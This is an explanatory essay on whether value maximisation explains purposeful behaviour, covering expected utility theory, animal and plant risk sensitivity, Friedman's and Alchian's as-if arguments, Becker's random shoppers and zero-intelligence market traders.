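# Does maximising value explain purposeful and intelligent behaviour?

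## What does it mean to say that behaviour maximises value?

Value maximisation is the idea that a chooser picks the option whose outcome it values most. Economists use this idea to explain purchases and investments, biologists to explain how animals feed, and psychologists and neuroscientists to explain how people and monkeys gamble. The mathematics goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that the same sum of money is worth less to a rich man than to a pauper. It took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about consistent preferences.

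Expected utility theory, which grew out of their work, has two uses. Philosophers mostly ask whether people ought to choose as it prescribes, while economists and biologists ask whether people and animals do choose that way, and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory makes faulty predictions about many real decisions, which leaves open whether people should follow it. Explaining behaviour belongs to the second use, where a claim about maximising can be much weaker than it sounds. "The bird maximises its chance of survival" might mean that the bird's past choices match a formula, that the formula predicts its next choice, or that something inside the bird weighs survival against starvation.

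### A bird and two feeding places

Suppose a small bird has time to visit one of two feeding places before dark on a winter afternoon. The safe place always yields 5 seeds. The risky place yields either 1 seed or 9 with equal probability, so both average 5. The bird cannot feed at night, and it starves unless it has eaten enough by dusk.

An outcome is a way things may turn out as a result of a choice: the bird lives through the night, or it starves. A constraint is a limit on which options are available, and here nightfall stops the bird from visiting both places. A preference ranks one thing above another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers; let survival have utility 1 and starvation 0. The expected utility of an option is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

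EU(option) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the option) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose the bird needs 4 more seeds. The safe place guarantees survival, so its expected utility is 1, while the risky place has an expected utility of 0.5. If the bird needs 7 more seeds, it will certainly die if it chooses the safe place, so the expected utility there is 0, while the risky place still has 0.5. A bird that maximises expected utility therefore chooses the safe place in the first case and the risky place in the second. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. One policy is to choose the safe place when 5 seeds are enough and the risky place when they aren't. Another is to choose by tossing a coin every afternoon.

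Which choice maximises utility depends heavily on what one counts as the outcome. If each seed were worth one unit of utility, the two places would tie at 5 every afternoon, and the theory would give no basis for choosing between them.

Biologists call this reasoning the energy budget rule, and *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) sets out its derivation. Suppose the bird's energy at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs an amount R to survive. Its chance of survival is 1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ)/σ and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A larger σ moves z closer to zero, which lowers the chance of survival when μ is above R and raises it when μ is below R. So between places with the same average, the bird should choose the steadier one if the average is enough and the more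 variable one if it is not.

The choice matters more when the average is closer to the threshold. With R = 1 and σ = 0.33, a bird averaging 1.1 survives about 62% of the time at the variable place and always at the constant one. A bird averaging 2.3 almost always survives at either place.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the bird's case, the biologist supplies the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived utilities from preferences. They imposed four conditions on preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the conditions as follows.

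Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with the original item and less money.

Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people balk at this when A is their own death and C is a gain of ten dollars, though the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence requires that the ranking of two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. For example, if B is at least as good as A, then a 30% chance of B is at least as good as a 30% chance of A, provided the other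 70% gives the same prize in both.

The theorem is that a chooser's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the chooser ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Results of this type are called representation theorems, and the consistency they require is called coherence.

We can build the utility function by asking about gambles. We set the utility of 1 seed to 0 and the utility of 9 seeds to 1. We then consider a gamble that gives either 9 seeds or 1 seed, and find the probability of 9 seeds at which the chooser is indifferent between the gamble and 5 seeds for sure. If that probability is 3/4, the utility of 5 seeds is 0.75. The even gamble at the risky place has an expected utility of only 0.5, so this chooser goes to the safe place.

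The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 turns 0, 0.75 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5 but leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. So utility has no absolute amount, and one chooser's 5 can't be compared with another's. The relative distances between utilities do matter. Utilities of 0, 0.25 and 1 put the three piles of seeds in the same order as 0, 0.75 and 1, but a chooser with the first set prefers to gamble.

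The conditions have teeth, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Imagine a draw of one ticket from a hundred, and two separate choices, the first between A and B and the second between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

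Many people choose B over A and C over D. Under expected utility theory, choosing B over A requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and choosing C over D requires the first quantity to be smaller than the second. No utility function over sums of money satisfies both. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", which removes the contradiction. But redefining outcomes in this way is also the first step towards the claim that every behaviour fits some utility function.

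The theorem does not establish that the chooser calculates anything, because its four conditions concern only preferences, not brains or procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that several philosophers have made for this point, which is that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory can also be described as having incoherent degrees of belief and not maximising expected utility. Since the agent's choices fit both descriptions, they cannot show which one is true.

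### Three readings of "it maximises utility"

On the descriptive reading, the sentence means that the choices observed so far fit some utility function. The predictive reading adds that this function, once fitted, forecasts new choices. On the causal reading, the system evaluates outcomes and the evaluation produces the choice. (What a utility is, beyond a number, is in dispute: Okasha, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), contrasts philosophers, who typically take utilities to be psychologically real, with economists, who typically take them merely to represent preferences.)

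The bird can satisfy the descriptive reading without the predictive one. Suppose a biologist watches it through a mild week, when 4 seeds are always enough, and it visits the safe place every day. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for 1, 5 and 9 seeds fit these choices perfectly. Then a cold snap raises the bird's need to 7 seeds, and it flies to the risky place, although the utilities predict the safe one. Real birds have behaved much like this. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues worked out utility functions for yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, from their choices between constant and variable numbers of seeds. As De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021) recount in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the curve was concave (each extra seed added less utility) for birds with energy to spare and convex (each extra seed added more) for birds running short, so a curve from one condition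 gives wrong predictions in the other.

Rhesus macaques show more clearly how a utility curve can fit choices without explaining them. Offered a medium squirt of juice or an even chance of a large or a small one, they reliably gamble, and a convex utility curve fits their choices. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) describes an experiment that tested that curve on a new pair of options: the usual gamble, and an option that strictly alternated between the large and the small squirt. Both deliver the same two rewards equally often, so if the curve were driving their choices, the monkeys should have had no preference. They strongly preferred the gamble. They also weakly preferred the alternating option to the medium squirt, so the curve can explain only a small part of their taste for risk.

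Assuming that an animal maximises value can predict its behaviour even when the causal reading is false. Suppose a switch in the bird sends it to whichever place has the more variable yield when its fat reserves drop below a certain level. Nothing in the bird represents the coming night or compares living with dying. A biologist who assigns utility 1 to survival will still forecast its choices correctly, even in weather the bird has never met, because natural selection favoured ancestors whose switch was set at the right level. An as-if explanation forecasts a system's behaviour by supposing that it maximises value, without claiming that it does so internally. The economist Milton Friedman argued that economics needs only explanations of this kind.

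Plants can make a similar switch. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) reports an experiment in which researchers grew pea plants with their roots split between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient concentration, but it was constant in one and variable in the other. The researchers predicted, by the same reasoning as for the bird, that the plants would favour the variable pot when nutrients were scarce and the constant pot when they were plentiful. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot at averages below 0.01 grams per litre and more in the constant pot at 0.15 and above. Pea plants have no nervous system, and the researchers did not know how the plants sense variation or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to risk. The prediction was correct even though no one had found a process in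 the plant that evaluates outcomes.

The causal reading does not guarantee the other two, either. Suppose someone studies Allais's tickets, picks B because they dread giving up a sure $2,400, and later picks C. They have weighed outcomes and acted on the result, but no utility function over money fits both choices.

### Purposeful, intelligent, agent

People who say that a creature maximises value often want to credit it with something more, and they tend to confuse three different claims about it. The provisional definitions below distinguish these claims.

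Behaviour is purposeful, or goal-directed, if it happens because of the outcome it tends to bring about. By this definition, the bird with the switch gambles on purpose, in order to survive, if a history of natural selection is enough to make the "because" true, but not if the bird must have survival in mind.

A system is intelligent to the extent that it can find ways to solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. The switch that works well for seeds in winter would not help with opening a latch. Alex Kacelnik, who co-wrote the pea study, was willing to model the plant's decisions as one would model an intelligent agent's, but he declined to conclude that plants are intelligent in the sense used for humans or other animals.

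The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action. Economists use the word far more loosely, for anything that chooses, so "chooser" is a safer term where deliberation is in doubt. An agent can act without a purpose, as a person does when drumming their fingers, or pursue a purpose very stupidly, as a gambler chasing losses may.

None of these definitions mentions maximising. That leaves it an open question whether maximisation accounts for any of the three.

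### What an explanation has to do

An explanation by maximisation should rule out some behaviour that could have occurred. The survival account of the bird does this near the threshold, where a bird that needs 4 seeds and goes to the risky place counts as evidence against it. Further from the threshold, the account rules out little. Reviewers have judged the experimental support for the energy budget rule weak, and Lim and colleagues reply that where the threshold is distant, natural selection hardly favours one choice over another, so caution, gambling and indifference are all to be expected. They may well be right, but then observing any of the three does not support the account, and the defence is fair only if biologists can measure an animal's distance from the threshold without looking at its choices.

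The explanation should also hold up when circumstances change. People's attitudes to risk shift with the wording of a problem, recent wins and losses, and mood. According to *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, modellers have responded with intricate utility functions tailored to specific contexts. Adding a new function for each context fits the behaviour already observed but doesn't predict what will happen in the next context. Even a supposedly irrelevant detail can change behaviour. Heilbronner and Hayden report that the macaques stopped favouring risk when the experimenters lengthened the pause between gambles from a few seconds to 90.

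Finally, it should do better than simpler alternatives, such as random choice or a crude habit. De Agrò and colleagues tested a utility curve in this way on black garden ants. Each ant learned to associate one odour with sugar water of constant strength and another with sugar water that alternated between weak and strong, then chose between the odours in a Y-shaped maze with no sugar in it. The proposed curve was logarithmic, so equal ratios of strength count as equal steps in value, and the alternating sugar water is worth the same as constant sugar water at the geometric average of the two strengths.

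| Constant feeder (moles of sugar per litre) | Variable feeder | Geometric average of variable feeder | Ants choosing the constant feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.32 | 58 of 64 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.39 | 48 of 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.3 | 21 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 0.71 | 28 of 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.61 | 13 of 64 |

Random choice cannot produce the results in the first row. An ant that maximised average sugar would have chosen the variable feeder in the second. A cruder habit, avoiding any odour that has ever come with the weakest drop, explains both of those rows but wrongly predicts a strong preference for the constant feeder in the third. There, the curve gives the two feeders equal value, and the ants split almost evenly. Across the five experiments, the geometric average also predicted choices significantly better than the ordinary average did.

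The fourth row fits the curve less well. The curve predicts a clear preference for the variable feeder, but the ants' choices did not differ reliably from chance. The researchers suggest that ants treat everything above 1.5 moles per litre as equally good, as earlier work had indicated, which would shrink the variable feeder's predicted advantage. The energy budget rule also remains a possible explanation, since it predicts caution in ants that can live more than a week without food, as these can. However, that rule compares feeders with equal averages, so it covers the first row but makes no definite prediction for the third.

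In the third row, the ants' choices also varied with which feeder they met first in training. Of the ants that met the constant feeder first, 71% later chose it, compared with 35% of those that met the variable feeder first. A utility function defined over sugar alone ranks the feeders the same way regardless of which came first.

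## How can random choice look deliberate?

Random choice was easy to rule out in the first ant experiment, because ants choosing at random would have split evenly between the two feeders, but it is much harder to rule out in a market. When the price of onions rises, people buy fewer onions. Economists usually explain this by saying that shoppers get as much as they can for their money, but the economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who filled their baskets at random would also buy fewer onions on average. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder described a market in which computer programs bid at random and still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

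Both results grew out of an older argument about whether it matters how people in business actually make decisions.

### Behaving as if

The textbook firm raises its output until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it. When economists in the 1930s and 1940s asked businessmen whether they did this, many said they priced at average cost. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that such answers did not test the theory. He argued that asking businessmen to explain their decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives, and that economists should judge a theory by its predictions.

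Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given where its neighbours are. This hypothesis predicts that foliage will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, and that the difference will shrink if something shades that side. He also suggested that an expert billiards player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles and could calculate them instantly. Similarly, he argued, a firm behaves as if it knew all its costs and the demand for its products, and had solved the equations for the highest expected return.

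He also explained why these fictions work. Leaves grow better where there is more sun. A player who couldn't somehow reach the results the formulas give would not be an expert. A business grows when its choices happen to match those of a well-informed maximiser and loses money when they don't, whatever drives those choices, even habit or pure chance.

If the as-if prediction holds because of selection, though, it is only as reliable as the selection. Friedman compared such theories to the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, and he counted the statement of where a formula works as part of the theory. To say where the as-if prediction works for firms, we need to know how quickly those that choose badly fail. A monopoly or a subsidy can keep a badly run firm in business for decades, and the as-if prediction then has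 little support.

### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) had already given selection a larger role. He doubted that a firm facing uncertainty could aim at maximum profit. Each action has a spread of possible profits, and the spreads overlap. If one investment has the higher average and another the narrower spread, the aim of maximising profit doesn't determine which the firm should choose. (A utility function over profits would settle the choice, as survival does for the bird in winter, but Alchian thought economists were still looking for a satisfactory one.) A firm survives by making some profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if every firm, including itself, makes less than it could.

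Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be travelling, although the travellers didn't know where the stations were. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course.

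Something similar can happen when wages rise. Suppose that half the firms in an industry employ ten workers per machine, the other half employ five, and no firm ever changes that ratio. Higher wages then drive half of the labour-heavy firms out of business. The average across firms falls from 7.5 workers per machine to about 6.7, just as it might if managers had responded to the higher wage. Alchian pointed out that the economist's prediction of fewer workers per machine would be right even if every manager could truthfully deny having adjusted the workforce.

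Long success doesn't prove foresight either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. Alchian estimated that a little over a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if heirs took over from the players, about a dozen after a thousand years. The chance that a pair is still playing after 2n tosses is roughly 1/√(πn), which gives about 80 pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand, so his estimates are a little high but of the right size. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by luck, and one can't tell without knowing how many firms started out.

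Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random, and sometimes innovate by copying badly. They also experiment, but he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best policy. A short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. Selection is similarly limited to the policies that firms have tried.

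The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour lasts and spreads. If a firm does the profitable thing by accident, other firms cannot learn from it what they should do. Winter added that weak competition exerts only weak selection on firms. Both points reduce the number of cases in which we can safely predict that a firm will act as if it maximised profit.

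### Shoppers who choose at random

Becker's argument, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), doesn't require anyone to go bankrupt. It needs only a budget.

A shopper has an income m and buys two goods, x at price p and y at price q. If the shopper spends everything, the purchases satisfy px + qy = m, which is the equation of a straight line, the budget line. Suppose the shopper picks a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely. That amounts to spending a random share of the income on x, anywhere between none of it and all of it. The average share is one half, so

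mean demand for x = m/(2p)

which falls as p rises.

A shopper who maximises the utility √(xy) buys exactly what the random shoppers buy on average, at every income and every price. Maximising √(xy) is the same as maximising xy, and the budget fixes y at (m − px)/q, so the shopper chooses the x that makes x(m − px)/q largest. This expression is zero at x = 0 and x = m/p, and it peaks halfway between them, at x = m/(2p), which is the random shoppers' average.

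With an income of $100 and both prices at $1, random shoppers buy 50 units of x on average. If the price of x doubles, they buy 25. Part of this drop occurs because $100 now buys less. To remove that effect, economists imagine raising the income just enough to keep the old average basket affordable. Fifty units of x at $2 and fifty of y at $1 cost $150, and random shoppers with $150 buy an average of 150/(2 × 2) = 37.5 units of x. They buy less x than before, even though they can still afford the old average basket, because more of the affordable baskets now consist mainly of y.

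A single random shopper may buy more x after its price doubles. Someone with $100 who happens to spend 10% of it on x at $1 a unit and 90% at $2 goes from 10 units to 45. If the two draws are independent and income stays at $100, one shopper in four will buy more x at the higher price. These individual differences average out in a large group. Among 10,000 random shoppers facing the old price, the average purchase will almost always be within one unit of 50.

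The shares don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006) showed in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* that if shoppers with income m spend an average fraction a of it on a good x with price p, their mean demand for x is am/p, however widely the individual fractions vary. A maximiser with the utility function x^a × y^(1−a) buys the same amount. The proof assumes that the average fraction stays the same when the price changes. If people spending 30% of their income on bread raised that to 70% when its price doubled, they would buy more bread than before.

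The budget explains which way purchases move when a price changes, but not why people spend more on bread than on salt. We have to estimate the average share spent on each good from the data, just as we estimate the exponent in the utility function. The budget also doesn't explain why richer households usually spend a smaller share of their income on food, since random shoppers with a constant average share would spend the same proportion at any income.

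Becker also considered shoppers at the opposite extreme, who repeat their last purchase whenever they can. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) recount how this works in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*. The shoppers first choose at random, with both goods priced at $1. The price of x then doubles, and all incomes rise to $150. Each shopper's old basket of 100 units now costs $100 plus $1 for each unit of x in it, so those who bought up to 50 units of x can repeat their order. If the rest pick a new basket at random, the average purchase of x falls from 50 to 31.25.

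Observing what people buy after prices fall could distinguish habit from random choice. If the price of x falls and incomes stay the same, every old basket remains affordable, so people who act out of habit will buy exactly what they bought before, which random choice does not predict.

For firms, Becker replaced the budget with the condition that a firm cannot run at a loss forever. A higher price lets a firm avoid a loss over a wider range of outputs, so firms that choose at random within that range produce more on average. Suppose that making Q units costs Q²/10 dollars in total. At a price of $5, a firm avoids a loss at any output up to 50, and random firms average 25 units. At $8, they average 40. A profit maximiser with the same costs would also produce 25 and 40. The random firms earn on average only two thirds of the maximiser's profit, but you couldn't tell this from the total quantity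 they supply.

### What the random shopper proves

Becker took his result as a defence of standard economics. Critics kept objecting that real people don't maximise, and he could now answer that even if they were right, demand would respond to prices the same way. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes his conclusion that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational".

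This is an odd defence, because if falling demand fits both descriptions equally well, it gives no reason to prefer the one that assumes maximising. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2018) makes this point in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*. He calls Becker's paper brilliant and thinks it makes the assumption of maximising superfluous. He finds it strange to keep an assumption because it makes no difference, since one could equally well assume that people maximise utility and that utility is purple. In his reading, institutions produce the results in Becker's model, because shops don't let people spend money they don't have, and firms that keep losing money close.

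Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reach a similar conclusion from Friedman's rule. Economists leave shoppers' hair colour out of their models because the models predict just as well without it. Becker showed that the law of demand also holds without assuming that shoppers maximise, so by the same rule economists could leave out that assumption.

The usual case for the efficiency of markets assumes that people buy what is best for them. Shoppers who choose at random waste some of their money. Suppose each has $100 to spend on two goods that sell for $1 a unit, and values x units of one and y units of the other at √(xy). A shopper who ends up with 90 units of one and 10 of the other gets a utility of √900 = 30, which 30 units of each would also have provided for $60. The other $40 is wasted. Averaged over all the random shoppers, the waste is about $21 in every $100. Total demand is the same as if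 nobody wasted anything, so demand curves alone can't show that a market serves people well.

One can still defend the maximising assumption if it explains more than a downward-sloping demand curve. If one shopper's purchases are consistent in a way that random purchases would not be, then maximising explains something that the budget does not. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro's *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2009) examines experiments that test the two models against each other. A later version, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, surveys six experiments in which Becker's random shopper is the rival hypothesis. Moscati and Tubaro judge the as-if defence "weak" in several senses, and think it has had a bad influence on how economists design such experiments. The random shopper has since become a standard benchmark in tests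 of whether an individual's choices are consistent.

The economist Israel Kirzner raised a different objection in 1962. He accepted that random shoppers respond to prices, but asked where the prices come from. Suppose a shop has 100 onions and its random customers want 120. Somebody has to notice that the onions ran out and decide to charge more. Kirzner thought that prices move towards the right level because people whose plans fail make better ones, which random and habitual shoppers never do. A discussion published by Liberty Fund (2017) makes the more general claim that without purposive action, nobody would make the discoveries that bring the plans of buyers and sellers into line. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, notes that Becker still relied on rational sellers, since his firms presumably observe the market and set prices sensibly.

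Becker's shoppers do take prices as given, so we can't use his model to answer Kirzner's objection. We would need a model of a market in which the random choosers set the prices themselves.

### A market of random bidders

In a double auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asks at any time, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Many stock exchanges work roughly like this. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith found that people trading in small double auctions quickly reach the equilibrium price, even though each of them knows only their own values or costs. At that price, buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell.

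Sunder's *The importance of structural rationality* describes how he and Gode came to replace human traders. Around 1989 he was teaching a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and his students traded an unnamed good, six as buyers and six as sellers. One seller, for example, had a cost of $34 for the first unit sold and $46 for the second. The theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties.

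The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Prices in that market started near $100, halfway between the lowest and highest prices allowed, and also moved to the predicted range, though they remained more volatile. The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one and ran a market with twelve copies of it. Its strategy was one line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value, with every price in the range equally likely. The programs had no memory, did not learn, and never looked for a better deal. Gode and Sunder called them zero-intelligence traders.

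A market's allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total they could have achieved. If a buyer who values a unit at $100 gets it from a seller whose cost is $60, the two together gain $40, whatever price they agree on. The random programs reached an efficiency of about 99%, practically the same as the students. Gode and Sunder suspected a fault in their software and spent months looking for one. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

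Gode and Sunder (1993) compared three kinds of market with the same supply and demand. In the third, computer programs made bids and asks at random across the whole price range, regardless of their own values and costs.

| Traders | Rule for bids and asks | Prices | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own judgement | Settle close to equilibrium | About 99% |
| Constrained programs | Random, but never at a loss | Scattered, but closer to equilibrium as a trading period goes on | About 99% |
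| Unconstrained programs | Random over the whole range | Scattered, with no tendency to settle | Well short of the maximum |

The unconstrained programs do worse because some of their trades destroy value. When a seller with a cost of $110 sells to a buyer who values the unit at $50, together they lose $60. Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and little from the traders' motives or intelligence.

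### Why random bids find the gains

Suppose a buyer values a unit at 1 and a seller's cost is 0. The bid and the ask are both random numbers between 0 and 1, so the bid is at least as high as the ask, and a trade happens, half the time. The probability that all ten of ten attempts fail is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, so at least one succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This takes no skill, because a failed attempt loses nothing and one success yields the whole gain.

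The chance of success also depends on the permitted range of prices. If the seller may ask anything up to 2, half of its asks are too high to succeed, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then only 94%, and it takes about 24 attempts to get back to 99.9%.

With more than two traders, the unit may go to a buyer who values it less than another does. Suppose there are also a great many buyers who value the unit at only 0.5. The largest possible gain is 1, when the first buyer gets the unit. In a sealed-bid auction, where everyone bids once and the highest bid wins, at least one of the other buyers will almost certainly bid close to 0.5. The first buyer bids below that half the time and loses the unit, which reduces the gain to 0.5. Expected efficiency is therefore 75%.

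If the rival buyers value the unit at b, the first buyer loses with probability b, and each loss wastes 1 − b. The expected waste is therefore b(1 − b), which is highest, at one quarter, when b is one half. Rivals who value the unit at 0.9 win nine times in ten but waste only 0.1 each time, while rivals who value it at 0.1 waste 0.9 but win only one time in ten. The rule that the highest bid wins makes large losses rare, much as if the traders were weighing the size of a loss against its probability, though none of them does.

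Sunder's simple model of a double auction allows any number of surplus buyers and sellers. One round of bids and asks gives an expected efficiency of 50%, as with the single pair above. Repeated rounds raise the minimum to about 81%, because the unit goes to the wrong buyer only if the right buyer's bid and the seller's ask both fall below the wrong buyer's bid. So 99% is not guaranteed, and how close a market gets depends on its rules and on how highly the traders who ought to be left out value the goods. Sunder also reports that efficiency declines when several markets feed into one another and traders hold inventories between them.

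Prices approach equilibrium for a related reason. Suppose three buyers value a unit at $120, $100 and $85, and three sellers have costs of $40, $60 and $80. The first trade could happen at almost any price between $40 and $120. But the buyer with the highest value tends to bid highest and the seller with the lowest cost tends to ask least, so these two often trade early and leave. If the last two traders are the $85 buyer and the $80 seller, their price must be between $80 and $85. The range of possible prices narrows as traders with high values and low costs leave, even though nobody learns what the good is worth.

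Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think these markets remove Kirzner's objection, since prices emerge from random bids with no planner or shrewd firm to set them. The markets do show that a price near equilibrium can arise without purposeful price-setters. But Kirzner's main concern was how people discover that their plans have failed and revise them. The random programs never revise anything, and they start each trading period again from the full range of prices.

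### How much the no-loss rule assumes

In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the average price among random traders matches the equilibrium price only when supply and demand are suitably symmetric. Suppose twelve sellers each have one unit and a cost of $50, and six buyers each value a unit at $100. Half the sellers will not sell, so competition should push the price down to $50. But random sellers who may not sell at a loss never ask less than $50, so no trade can fall below that price to offset the trades above it, and the average is too high. Cliff and Bruten then designed traders that raise or lower their profit margins in response to recent bids and trades, and these came much closer to equilibrium.

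Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat go further in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* and deny that prices in the original random markets converge at all. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in simulated markets of random programs and 1.70 in human markets. They ask the reader to imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the morning pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and the third $736, and the same thing happens the next day. Few people would say that prices in such a market had converged, even if the last trade of each day was at about the right price.

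For comparison, they ran a model in which each trader uses past bids and asks to estimate how likely an offer is to succeed, then makes the offer with the highest expected gain. The typical standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as for people. These traders do maximise, in the sense that the program chooses each offer by calculating expected gain. But Cliff and Bruten's traders, which only nudge their margins up and down, also bring prices close to equilibrium. Steady prices seem to require some kind of learning, which need not be maximisation.

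Their other criticism concerns the rule against trading at a loss, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and described as a discipline that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no market could impose it. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but to stop her from bidding more than the goods are worth to her, it would have to find out that value and confiscate any money she brought beyond it. They consider the rule a condition of individual rationality, meaning that a trader accepts only trades that leave her no worse off. Since the programs succeeded with this rule and failed without it, the traders' own behaviour must account for much of the efficiency. Tubaro has also argued that the no-loss rule is a form of rationality.

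This criticism identifies a real difference between no-loss bidders and Becker's shoppers. The shoppers' budget depends on prices and income, which anyone could check, and it limits them whatever they want. A no-loss bidder has to compare each price with a private value, so an observer who didn't know that value couldn't tell whether the bidder had obeyed the rule.

Sunder now concedes most of this. He writes that the traders need the judgement to avoid losses, and that choosing at random within such limits is at best an extremely weak pursuit of self-interest. He also thinks the rule is so weak that it hardly differs from a requirement to pay one's debts. That is nearly true in an experiment, where a trader with no other money who buys a unit for $90 and redeems it for $70 can't pay. Most buyers outside the laboratory do have other money, and in their case Gjerstad and Shachat are right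 that only the buyer's own judgement prevents the loss.

Even so, the rule falls far short of maximising, because it rules out losses but ignores the size of gains. A buyer who values a unit at $100 is as ready to bid $99 as $40, although the $40 bid might leave her $60 better off and the $99 bid as little as $1. But Gjerstad and Shachat point to a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, which shows that if people keep making random proposals that would not leave them worse off, then under fairly weak conditions they will eventually reach an allocation that nobody can improve on without harming someone else. The auctions fall short of this partly because they forbid resale. If a buyer who values the unit at 0.5 could resell it to the buyer who values it at 1, they would recover the lost gain.

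### A stock exchange and a learning trader

Laboratory markets are small, and their designers choose the supply and demand. In 2005 J. Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko tested random trading against records from the London Stock Exchange. In their model, orders to buy and sell arrive at random, and some expire at random. They measured the rates at which orders arrived and disappeared for eleven stocks, and used those rates in the model to predict each stock's behaviour. The model explained 96% of the variance between stocks in the spread, which is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller asks. It also explained 76% of the variance in how fast prices wander.

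These figures are impressive for a model in which no one has a strategy. But the model takes the rates of orders as given, and those rates may well reflect thousands of people trying to make money, so the figures do not show that traders in London act at random. Given those rates, the rules for matching orders seem to explain most of the differences in spread between stocks, and the reasons behind the orders seem to add little to the explanation.

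In 2018 Mason Wright and Michael Wellman tested whether traders could do better than bidding at random. They started from simulated markets in which every trader used the best available mix of random strategies, then searched for better ones using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The learned strategies took account of current bids and asks, and of how likely an order was to go through. They beat the random strategies, but a well-tuned random strategy earned nearly as much. An observer who looked only at profits might therefore have trouble telling which traders were paying attention to the market.

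### Order in the crowd and purpose in the trader

The utility function √(xy) exactly describes the average purchases of Becker's shoppers, but not those of any individual shopper. If the three readings of "it maximises utility" apply to anything here, they apply to an imaginary person who buys the average basket. That person's purchases fit the function, and the function predicts what the crowd will buy at a new price, but neither the crowd nor any shopper in it evaluates baskets.

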